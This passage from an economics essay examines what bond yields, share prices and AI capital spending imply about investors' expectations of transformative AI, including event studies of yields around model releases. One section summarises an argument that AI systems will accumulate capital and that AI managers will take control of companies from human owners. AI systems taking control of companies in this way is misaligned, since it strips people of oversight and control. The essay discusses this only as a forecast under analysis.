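| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

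The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general shareholder vote, where the founders' share has a majority, elects the other three. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. This is the only case in which public shareholders could decide the outcome. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, but neither has any general votes.

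The founders' interests are partly the same as the public's. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 9% of the company. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with around 2% of the profits but still 50.1% of the vote. They would then lose about two cents of every dollar the company spent on something other than its shareholders. The trust would lose nothing, because its share has no claim on profits.

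The company can also issue more stock. Under the charter in force before the listing, the board could do this by a simple majority, with some protection against dilution for certain kinds of issue (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). New stock dilutes Class A holders' share of the profits but cannot reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

None of this means that Anthropic's controllers intend to take anything from shareholders, and weak voting rights are now common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the US had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

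This record is reassuring about ordinary times, when controllers want to sell more shares later and courts can punish them for stealing. But a company whose AI had made it richer than most governments might never need outside investors again.

Contracts protect lenders and suppliers, so they don't need votes. Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing, according to Zinner. Those payments come before anything its shareholders receive. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over what happens if the company fails to pay rent. Class A holders have no equivalent right to a dividend, so a company bond is safer than a share if the only danger is that insiders keep the profits.

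### Whether old capital would still matter

People who expect AGI disagree about whether owning capital beforehand would help. *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay by L Rudolf L, argues that existing capital would matter more than ever. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the reasoning. AI would do all the work, including starting companies, so nobody could get rich through talent or effort. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return. Today's differences in wealth would then last forever, even as the economy grew explosively.

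*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owning capital will not keep humans in power, even if the law holds and nobody seizes anything. Its main example is the European landowning aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within one or two centuries it had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, earned much more than land, and their founders kept a large part of the gains. The essay predicts that AI systems will similarly build up capital of their own, as the founders did.

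The essay also argues that owners have little real power over managers, who know far more about the business. AI managers would be smarter and faster than the owners, and better at coordinating with each other. People might therefore lose control of companies long before they lost legal ownership.

This is a fairly convincing argument about power, but a much weaker one for holding bonds. The essay's guess is that existing owners capture less than half of the value in a fast-changing economy. If exactly half of the new wealth goes to newcomers each time the economy doubles, the original owners' share shrinks by a quarter with each doubling. After ten doublings, or about 26 years of 30% annual growth, they have 6% of the economy. But the economy is about a thousand times as large, so they are 58 times as rich as at the start. A fixed payment would have shrunk to a thousandth of its original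 share of the economy. According to the essay's own forecast, people who invest well become much richer as they lose influence.

A different weakness of L Rudolf L's argument is that it needs property rights to last. If AI does all the work, states have less reason to protect the people who used to do it, including most small shareholders. Other participants in the debate worry that AI could fake documents and video so well that owners might struggle to prove what they own, or to check that they are getting what a company owes them. Bondholders would have the same problem, since their claims are also entries in a register.

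Many who say money won't matter after AGI expect people to be dead or to have everything they want. Neither expectation is a reason to prefer bonds to stocks.

Extreme inequality would also create pressure to take wealth lawfully. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once capital can fully replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved most and invested for the long run. Unless the rich became far more generous, only a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income could prevent this. Such a tax would favour bonds over stocks only if it fell mainly on company profits. If it taxed stocks and bonds at the same rate, their relative values would stay the same. A person with a modest index fund might pay nothing if the tax exempted small fortunes.

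## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

News of faster AI progress should raise bond yields if investors expect to share in a boom, and lower them if investors expect AI to take their income. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the dates when companies released new AI models.

The study used bonds instead of stocks because a safe bond's payment never changes. If the bond's price moves, investors must have changed how much they value money received on the payment date. A share price can also move because investors have changed their expectations about profits.

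### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. The dates run from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2's on 11 December 2025. These four labs most often had models near the top of Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers.

Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and again from 30 before to 30 after. They started before the release because some outsiders see a model before the public does. The evaluator METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

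The windows overlap because 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. An average trading day that year fell inside about two of the shorter windows and four of the longer ones, so a simple average would count the same fall in yields several times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that divides each day's change among the releases around it. If a day comes ten days before one release and three days after another, the regression treats that day's change as the sum of a "ten days before" effect, a "three days after" effect, and noise. It finds the effects that best fit all the days, and adding those effects gives the total change around a typical release. This assumes that every release has the same effect, which is clearly not quite true, but ignoring the overlap would be worse.

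Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before it. TIPS yields fell too. A drop of 0.1 points raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%, so owners of long bonds gained around these releases. The usual case against bonds predicts that they would lose. (MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article about an earlier version, has bond prices falling, but it was yields that fell.)

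### Testing for coincidence

Yields move all the time, so some sets of 30 dates will show a fall by chance. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to see how surprising the fall around the AI model releases was.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. For the ten-year Treasury yield over the longer window, about 100 of the random sets of dates produced a fall at least as large as the real one. Including equally large rises gives a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a movement at least this large about 4% of the time. The test assumes that release timing within a year is random.

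Labs may hurry out a model when a rival releases one. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the actual spacing between release dates and shifting the yield history relative to them by up to 199 trading days in each direction. It assumes that daily changes in yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It leaves out the last eight release dates because fewer than 199 trading days of data follow them.

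Both tests cover 12 bonds of different types and maturities, which makes it more likely that at least one result looks significant by chance. The p-values in the table are corrected for this.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that were good news about AI progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
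| 13 that were bad news about AI progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, the 15-day result passes the usual 5% threshold in the permutation test and a looser 10% threshold in the time-shift test. The 30-day result passes neither. Testing two windows also makes a chance finding more likely. The simplest correction is to double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 in the permutation test and 0.16 in the time-shift test. This evidence is suggestive, but a sceptic could reasonably attribute it to chance.

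### Good news and bad news

The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases classified as good news about the speed of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi classified releases using forecasts from Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have predicted when someone will announce a general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a difficult conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast moved to an earlier date around the release, and as bad news if it moved later.

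Yields fell clearly around the good-news releases and showed no clear change around the others. That alone does not prove that the two groups differ, because results from only 13 releases can be very noisy. Across all 30 releases, those that brought the forecast forward most also tended to have the largest falls in yields in the shorter window. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

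If faster progress lowers yields, disappointing progress should raise them, but it did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that their bad-news releases may really have been mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the bad-news ones. But this forecast was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and did not move around 18 of the 30 releases, so the asymmetry remains mostly unexplained.

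It is also odd that yields fell on average across all the releases. Investors who anticipate news correctly should be surprised in each direction about equally often. These investors would have had to be surprised in the same direction for three years, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could have profited by buying long bonds two weeks before each release. That can happen if a technology keeps beating expectations, but it becomes less plausible the longer the pattern continues.

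### Other news

Ten-year Treasury yields fell by about a percentage point in the last two months of 2023, as inflation slowed and the Federal Reserve signalled that it would cut rates. Three of the 30 releases came in those two months. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and the first Claude model were released, and investors tend to buy Treasuries when banks fail.

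Andrews and Farboodi tried dropping every possible set of one, two or three dates. Yields still fell around the remaining good-news releases, though for some sets the fall was no longer statistically significant. They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. Then they drew their random dates only from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions or major economic reports, in case releases tended to coincide with one of these. The fall in long-term yields was still unusually large.

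These checks make it unlikely that a single event or a regular announcement caused the result. They do less to rule out a slow change, such as several months of falling inflation, that coincided with a cluster of releases.

Another reason for caution is that, around the good-news releases, TIPS yields fell most at the shortest maturities in the data, which start at two years. Investors who had changed their minds about the economy of the 2040s would have had more reason to reprice thirty-year bonds than two-year ones. A large fall at two years looks more like a change in what investors expected from the Federal Reserve or the near-term economy.

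### What a simple model implies

In the Ramsey rule with extinction risk, r = ρ + δ + γg, the real interest rate (r) can fall because investors expect slower growth (g) or because they see a smaller yearly chance (δ) of either extinction or unlimited abundance.

Andrews and Farboodi applied a more detailed version of this rule to TIPS. To leave out the near future, they used forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting at a later date, here ten years ahead. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other days. If δ explains all of the fall, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome dropped by 0.098 percentage points. If g explains all of it and γ is 2, expected yearly growth dropped by half as much, or 0.049 percentage points.

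Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but its effect builds up over time, so distant forward rates should have fallen more than near ones. Both fell by nearly the same amount, so in the model uncertainty explains almost none of the decline.

Over 30 releases, the changes add up to 1.47 percentage points of yearly growth or 2.93 percentage points of yearly probability. Both totals are hard to believe. The first is more than half of the 2.5% growth that the typical forecaster expects for the United States. The second is possible only if investors started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, because a probability cannot fall below zero. That equals an almost 60% chance that within thirty years everyone would be dead or have all they could want. Opposite news on other days could have cancelled some of either total. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly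 large and regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS helps separate the two readings. If only the chance of an extreme outcome had changed, a Treasury and a TIPS due on the same date would have gained by the same percentage, just as a dividend and a bond payment would, and the ratio of their prices would not have changed.

Around the releases, Treasury prices rose relative to TIPS prices at maturities of nine years or more, and the change was clearer at longer maturities. A smaller chance of an extreme outcome therefore can't be the whole explanation.

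However, this does not establish that investors lowered their growth forecasts. Treasuries and TIPS differ mainly in their exposure to inflation, so Treasuries also outperform TIPS when expected inflation falls. TIPS yields could have fallen entirely because an extreme outcome seemed less likely, and Treasury yields could have fallen further because investors also expected lower inflation.

### How the findings changed

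The table shows how the estimates changed between versions of the study. Each row gives two alternative interpretations of the same fall in yields around an average release.

| Version | Labs | Release dates | Fall in expected yearly growth, if γ is 2 (percentage points) | Or fall in yearly chance of an extreme outcome (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5 | 15 | 0.066 | 0.132 |
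| September 2025 | 5 | 15 | 0.104 | 0.208 |
| July 2026 | 4 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.098 |

The original version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and suggested that these releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. Its estimates accidentally used the wrong sample, and the September version corrected them. The estimates have halved since then, but the change is hard to interpret because the method also changed. The September figures use ordinary Treasuries and loans starting four years ahead, while the latest ones use TIPS and loans starting ten years ahead.

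In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi also reported that yields moved more consistently in one direction around releases, but not by more than usual. The economists had expected the opposite, since important news should cause large movements but could be good or bad. The fall in yields was larger in 2023 than in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant by the end of the window.

The link with Metaculus forecasts is also new. In the September version, the forecast arrival date for a weaker kind of general AI moved earlier around releases, but the date for the more demanding kind showed no clear change. The 2026 version uses the more demanding question to sort individual releases into good and bad news. It also draws a more modest conclusion, that investors may take transformative AI seriously, and leaves open whether they expect it to help or hurt growth.

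### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed: the company keeps the trained model private and sells access to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, adding releases from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Long-term yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open-weight ones. The table shows the change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it.

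| Bond | Open-weight releases (percentage points) | Closed releases (percentage points) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year Treasury | −0.045 | −0.098 | 0.053 |
| 10-year Treasury | +0.128 | −0.195 | 0.323 |
| 30-year Treasury | +0.128 | −0.176 | 0.304 |
| 10-year TIPS | +0.065 | −0.124 | 0.189 |
| 30-year TIPS | +0.068 | −0.096 | 0.164 |

When Björkegren combined the two groups, the change was close to zero, so it would be wrong to say that AI releases in general lower bond yields.

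The rise around open releases is the weaker part of this result. For TIPS it could easily be chance, and for Treasuries it became harder to distinguish from ordinary movements after Björkegren controlled for other news. The difference between open and closed releases was more robust, but the two kinds often came close together. For example, OpenAI released an open-weight model on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, which is closed, two days later. The windows around these two releases cover almost the same days, so the regression's estimates of separate effects depend heavily on releases that were further apart.

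Björkegren also tested other explanations for the difference between open and closed models, such as the models' quality or whether Chinese labs made them, but none accounted for it. The direction of the Metaculus forecast didn't either, which seems to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's result. The two findings may be compatible, because Björkegren's comparison mixed open and closed models, whose opposite effects could hide the pattern. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but less clearly.

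Open and closed models work in much the same way, so if the difference is real, investors must be reacting to something besides the technology. Björkegren raises the possibility that they care about who will receive the gains. Open models might spread the gains among many companies and their customers, while closed ones might concentrate them among a few owners. Bond buyers would then expect to be richer with open models and perhaps poorer with closed ones. Another possibility is that open models encourage many more companies to borrow and invest in AI.

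### Rival explanations

Several explanations could account for yields falling on good news about AI.

| Explanation | Why yields would fall | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Lower growth | Investors conclude that AI will do less for growth, or even harm it | Professional growth forecasts fall after releases |
| Fewer extreme outcomes | Savers become more confident that money will still matter | Yields on safe bonds fall in every country |
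| Displacement | Workers expect to earn less, and save more in safe bonds | Households expect lower incomes while share prices rise |
| Saving by the rich | AI's owners become wealthier and save much of the gain | Share prices rise, and rich households save more |
| Public finances | Higher tax revenue makes US debt safer | US yields fall more than those of governments with little debt |

The displacement explanation and the saving-by-the-rich explanation both require good AI news to make shareholders richer. Yet neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved much more than usual around the good-news releases. This is only weak evidence against the two explanations, because share prices are so volatile that a rise of one or two percent could go unnoticed.

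Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of insuring US debt against default mostly did not respond to the releases, but this is weak evidence about public finances because that price barely responds to news about the deficit either. If only Treasuries had become safer, the gap between their yields and those of company bonds should have widened around good news, but it widened around the bad-news releases instead. However, Treasuries rose in value relative to TIPS, as one would expect if investors had become less worried that the government would inflate away its debt.

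The asset manager PIMCO's commentary *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* attributes around half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. PIMCO thinks AI is making investors save more as a precaution and improving the government's finances. The precautionary saving is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's model, in which uncertainty played almost no role. Both calculations use a model to split the same small movements in yields into components, and neither split is very reliable.

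Comparing American and foreign bonds would be a cleaner test of why yields fell. If Swiss yields fell as much as American ones around the same releases, the US budget could hardly be the main reason. If yields fell only in the United States, a worldwide change in the expected chance of human extinction would be an unlikely cause.

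## What yields, share prices and investment implied in 2026

At the end of 2022 the 30-year US real yield was 1.6%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in their 2023 forum post that investors would have demanded a much higher yield if they had expected transformative AI within thirty years, whether its effects were good or bad. If that is right, the doubling of the yield to 3.3% by December 2026 might be evidence that more investors now expect transformative AI, but only if AI pushed yields up. Analysts spent much of the autumn arguing about whether it had.

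### Yields and share prices

The yield on ordinary 30-year Treasuries rose from 4.63% on 27 February to 5.66% on 5 October, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). On 15 October the 30-year yield was 5.43% and the 10-year yield was 5.10%, according to Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury's 10-Year and 30-Year Yields Fall 9 Basis Points* (2026) gives the US Treasury's figure for the 30-year yield that day as 5.48%. On 3 December the 30-year yield was 5.42% and the 10-year yield was 5.07%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report.

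Real yields were high too. The 10-year TIPS yield rose from 2.06% in July 2025 to 2.36% in July 2026, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), and Yicai put it at 2.93% on 3 December. The 30-year TIPS yield that day was 3.31%. Ordinary Treasuries of both maturities yielded about 2.1 percentage points more than TIPS, so investors apparently expected inflation of around 2% despite a war and expensive oil.

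The two TIPS yields together imply a real interest rate of roughly 3.5% for the years 2036 to 2056, since thirty years at 3.31% earns about as much as ten years at 2.93% followed by twenty at 3.5%. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the Ramsey rule then implies expected growth of 2.5% a year, which is what the typical forecaster expects for the United States. The same calculation with the 1.6% yield of 2022 gives growth of only 0.6%, so the low yield of 2022 is harder to explain this way than the high yield of 2026.

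Between the start of 2026 and 5 November, analysts' forecasts of earnings for the S&P 500 rose 34% while share prices rose only 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The ratio of prices to the next twelve months' forecast earnings therefore fell from about 22 to 17.7, below its ten-year average of 19.1.

The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December (Yardeni, *US MARKET CALL*, 2026). Analysts expected earnings of $427.70 a share in 2027 (MarketWatch, *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year*, 2026), so the index stood at about 17.1 times expected earnings. Such forecasts have been 5.9% too high on average over the past 25 years. If the 2027 forecast is too high by the same percentage, the index stood at about 18 times actual 2027 earnings.

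By a different measure, shares were very expensive. The Shiller ratio divides prices by average earnings over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation. It was near 39 in early November, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article on an AI-assisted news site. In *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, Leger (2026) takes a high ratio as a sign of poor long-term returns, though not of an imminent crash. The two ratios differ so much because forecast earnings for 2027 are more than twice the average of the past decade. Whether shares are cheap depends on whether those profits last.

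The discounting argument predicts that the ratio will fall even as profits rise sharply if investors dislike uneven spending enough. The ratio would also fall if investors thought the new profits were temporary, or if real yields had risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Growth, borrowing, deficits and the Federal Reserve

In the month to 25 September, the five-year Treasury yield rose by 0.72 percentage points. The real yield accounted for 0.66 points of this, and expected inflation for the rest. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reports that some analysts read the rise in real yields as a sign of a stronger economy. Other data were consistent with this reading. New claims for unemployment insurance were near a 57-year low, and analysts expected third-quarter profits to be 29% higher than a year earlier.

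This split rules out fear of inflation as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the cause was growth. Real yields also rise if the central bank tightens policy, if companies or the government borrow more, or if investors want more compensation for holding long bonds. Five years is also a short horizon for measuring changed expectations about transformative AI, and "stronger growth" here meant roughly 3% a year.

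AI companies' borrowing could raise yields because investors have to buy the new bonds. According to MSCI, these bonds might raise yields more than other bonds do, partly because AI companies keep their interest payments fixed. Many large borrowers, such as banks, sell fixed-rate bonds and then use contracts called swaps to exchange the fixed payments for ones that float with short-term rates. AI companies don't do this, and they also convert their floating-rate loans into fixed ones. Each dollar they borrow therefore leaves investors with more long-term interest-rate risk than a dollar borrowed by a company that swaps to floating payments.

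Oracle arranged a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to fund one year of building, and Alphabet raised billions more that month by selling bonds in sterling and Swiss francs. The estimates by Bhatt and colleagues imply that extra government debt worth 1% of GDP adds 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points to the ten-year yield. The five largest spenders are on course to invest about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. If they borrowed the full amount for both years, and their bonds affected yields as much as government debt does, the ten-year yield would rise by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The 30-year yield rose by about 0.6 points between the start of 2026 and 3 December. The companies' borrowing probably explains some of that rise, but less than half.

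The borrowing explanation is largely compatible with the growth explanation, because companies borrow to build data centres when they expect AI to be profitable. In Caballero's model, such a boom raises interest rates even if the optimism behind it is mistaken. MSCI expects the effect of this borrowing to weaken as lenders charge AI companies more and banks approach their limits on lending to any one borrower.

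Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for the rise in long-term yields, which had passed their levels from before the 2008 financial crisis. Brooks points out that companies are borrowing far less, relative to their saving, than they did in the internet boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards. On this view, investors want a higher yield because public debt is growing out of control.

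Deficits don't easily explain the timing of the rise, because investors already knew about them in February, when the 30-year yield was 0.8 points lower than in December. By the same estimates from Bhatt and colleagues, a rise of 0.6 points would require news that increased expected debt by 12% to 20% of GDP. Investors may have become less tolerant of the same deficits, as they sometimes do. But they were not expecting the government to inflate its debt away, because ordinary Treasuries would then have lost more value than TIPS.

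Expected central bank policy best explains the shortest yields. On 1 December, traders treated a quarter-point rise at the Federal Reserve's next meeting as certain, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). They expected at least three rises by the end of 2027, with oil at nearly $96 a barrel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026). A boom in the 2040s cannot explain the two-year TIPS yield, which was already 2.81%.

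However, three quarter-point rate rises that the Fed reversed after two years would add only about 0.05 points to a thirty-year yield. The 3.5% real rate for 2036 to 2056 must depend mostly on something else, such as growth, debt or a general reluctance to hold long bonds.

### Three sell-offs

Investors had doubts about AI several times that autumn, and each episode was a small test of these explanations. If hopes for AI had pushed yields up, yields should have fallen when those hopes faded.

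In mid-October, bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, dropped below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner estimated that AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but projected only $3.6 trillion. On 15 October the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points and the 30-year by 0.10, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected, which would normally push yields up. Yardeni concluded that investors were lowering their growth forecasts, and that strong growth had caused most of the earlier rise in yields.

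When AI shares fell in the week of the US midterm elections in early November, long-term interest rates mostly did not fall with them. Investors were worried about tighter rules for data centres, and Brooks calls the episode a perfect natural experiment. Two-year and ten-year yields dipped, but the interest rate for a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not fall. Dow Jones figures are consistent with this. The 30-year yield was about 5.31% at the end of October and still close to that on 9 November. On 6 November, the government reported 165,000 new jobs instead of the 70,000 that economists expected, and the two-year yield rose by 0.05 percentage points, more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. Brooks argues that it should have risen less if growth depended heavily on AI.

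The experiment is less clean than Brooks suggests. An election changes expectations about taxes and spending as well as about data centres, so expected deficits were not constant that week. Tighter rules might hurt the owners of AI companies without changing anyone's view of growth in the 2040s. The jobs figure is also a single observation.

Later in November the test gave the opposite result again. The S&P 500 fell to a low of 6,910 on 20 November, during what Yardeni calls the "AI Panic Attack". The 30-year yield fell for six straight trading days to 23 November, by a total of 0.185 percentage points, and rose again as shares recovered.

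Long yields therefore fell in two of the three episodes, which counts against deficits being the only explanation. The falls don't show which of the other explanations is right, because weaker growth, less borrowing and a more cautious Fed would all lower yields if AI disappointed. Frightened investors also tend to sell shares of any kind and buy Treasuries, which lowers yields too. Yields can also move a long way without any news about AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, and it is hard to believe that anyone's view of the distant future changed that much in ten days.

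(These falls came with bad news about AI, whereas yields around model releases fell on good news. That is not necessarily a contradiction, since October's worry was about who would pay for data centres and a model release is news about the technology.)

### What the spending implies

Companies' investment is more direct evidence of what people expect, because the managers who approve it lose money if they are wrong. Wachter and Wachter try to work out what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle must believe to invest as they do.

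| Year | Capital spending by the five companies ($ billion) | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

Suppose AI equipment lasts four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year. Spending of $155 billion a year is then just enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion. Now suppose productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor X. In the model, companies then want X times as much equipment. They buy it all in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. As a multiple of the original $620 billion, their spending over the four years is

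0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X = 1.75X − 0.75

Actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the original equipment, so X is about 2.7. If productivity had risen by less, the companies would be wasting money.

Much of that total is Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, for which no company has issued formal guidance. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, X would be about 2.4, so the result does not depend heavily on that estimate. But it measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds as if it will win. Their separate calculations for each company give factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

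The 2.7-fold jump applies to a sector that produced only about 3% of output, so on its own it adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. To get a larger effect, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output afterwards | Total addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
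| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump happens. The probabilities are not derived from the spending, so the table shows what further jumps would do but gives little evidence of how likely they are.

Even the scenario they call a singularity is far from explosive. An extra 58% over seven years is 6.8% a year, while 30% a year would make the economy more than six times as large. Some people in the industry expect more. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted would add $52 trillion to yearly output, which would take roughly one more jump than the singularity scenario. But companies are not yet building for anything like that. The singularity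 scenario needs almost $13 trillion of AI equipment, about eight times as much as the first jump alone justifies. (They might not be able to build it faster even if they wanted to, given how long power stations and chip factories take.)

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer expected growth after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of 1.06% and the 30-year TIPS yield was 2.7%. Adding an assumed equity premium of 5% to the TIPS yield gives a required return on shares of about 8%. By the Gordon formula, dividends must then grow by about 7% a year. If the AI sector has a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump, its expected growth is 6.8% a year, which is close to that rate. The whole economy's expected growth approaches the same rate as AI comes to make up most of it.

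This is the weakest step. US companies buy back a lot of their own shares, which lets dividends per share grow faster than total dividends, so 7% growth per share could mean 5% growth in the total. The 5% premium is also an assumption. The paper's own model, with risk aversion at 3, never produces a premium above 3.53%, which would imply growth near 5%. Under this method, any rise in real yields also raises implied growth unless share prices fall enough to offset it. With December's TIPS yield and the same dividend yield, implied growth would be 0.6 percentage points higher, even if deficits had caused the entire rise in yields.

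The 7% figure is an average over very different futures. There is a 44% chance that no further jump happens between 2030 and 2050. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an expected 30% to GDP by 2050, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 5% to 58%.

### Why so much growth barely moves the safe rate

Wachter and Wachter then calculate how a 4% yearly chance of a jump would affect interest rates and the equity premium. The last row of the table is a limiting case in which the AI sector has become the whole economy, so each jump immediately raises consumption by 93%.

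| Case | Safe real rate, γ = 1 | Equity premium, γ = 1 | Safe real rate, γ = 3 | Equity premium, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.90% | 0.12% | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| Moderate | 4.11% | 0.13% | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative | 4.37% | 0.18% | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Singularity | 4.81% | 0.37% | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI is the whole economy | 5.85% | 1.84% | 4.16% | 3.53% |

In the limiting case, the chance of a jump adds about 3.7 percentage points to average yearly growth. If that growth were certain, the safe rate would also rise by 3.7 points, because the model sets the elasticity of intertemporal substitution at 1. With an uncertain jump and γ at 3, the safe rate rises by only 0.53 points, from 3.63% to 4.16%.

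Most of the difference comes from how the growth arrives. In 24 years out of 25 there is no jump, and in the other year consumption nearly doubles. A cautious investor cannot count on the jump, and with γ at 3 would swap the gamble for certain extra growth of about 1.5% a year, which would raise the safe rate by 1.5 points. Because the growth is uncertain, the investor also values an asset that pays the same in the many years without a jump, and demand for that asset lowers the safe rate by roughly another point.

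The missing 3.1 points go into the equity premium, which rises from 0.39% to 3.53%. The total return that investors require on a claim to the whole economy rises by 3.7 points whatever their risk aversion (γ), which affects only how the rise is split between the safe rate and the equity premium. The safe rate accounts for slightly more than half of the rise at γ = 1 and almost none of it at γ = 6.

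A 4% yearly chance of a jump in consumption adds up to 71% over thirty years. So in this model, investors can believe that consumption will probably nearly double in a single jump within thirty years, yet a safe bond yields only half a point more than it would without that possibility. The yield on an actual Treasury might rise even less, because Wachter and Wachter estimate that two extra points of yearly growth would improve the government's finances enough to lower the yield by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

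### How much explosive growth the yields allow

The earlier formula for the most that a boom can add to a yield can also be used to infer the probability of a boom or extinction. This requires knowing what the real yield would be with no prospect of either, and comparing that with the actual yield. The table does this for the yields of 3 December 2026, assuming that either event would make the bond's payment nearly worthless.

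| Real yield with no prospect of a boom or extinction | Probability within ten years (from the 2.93% yield) | Probability within thirty years (from the 3.31% yield) |
|---|---|---|
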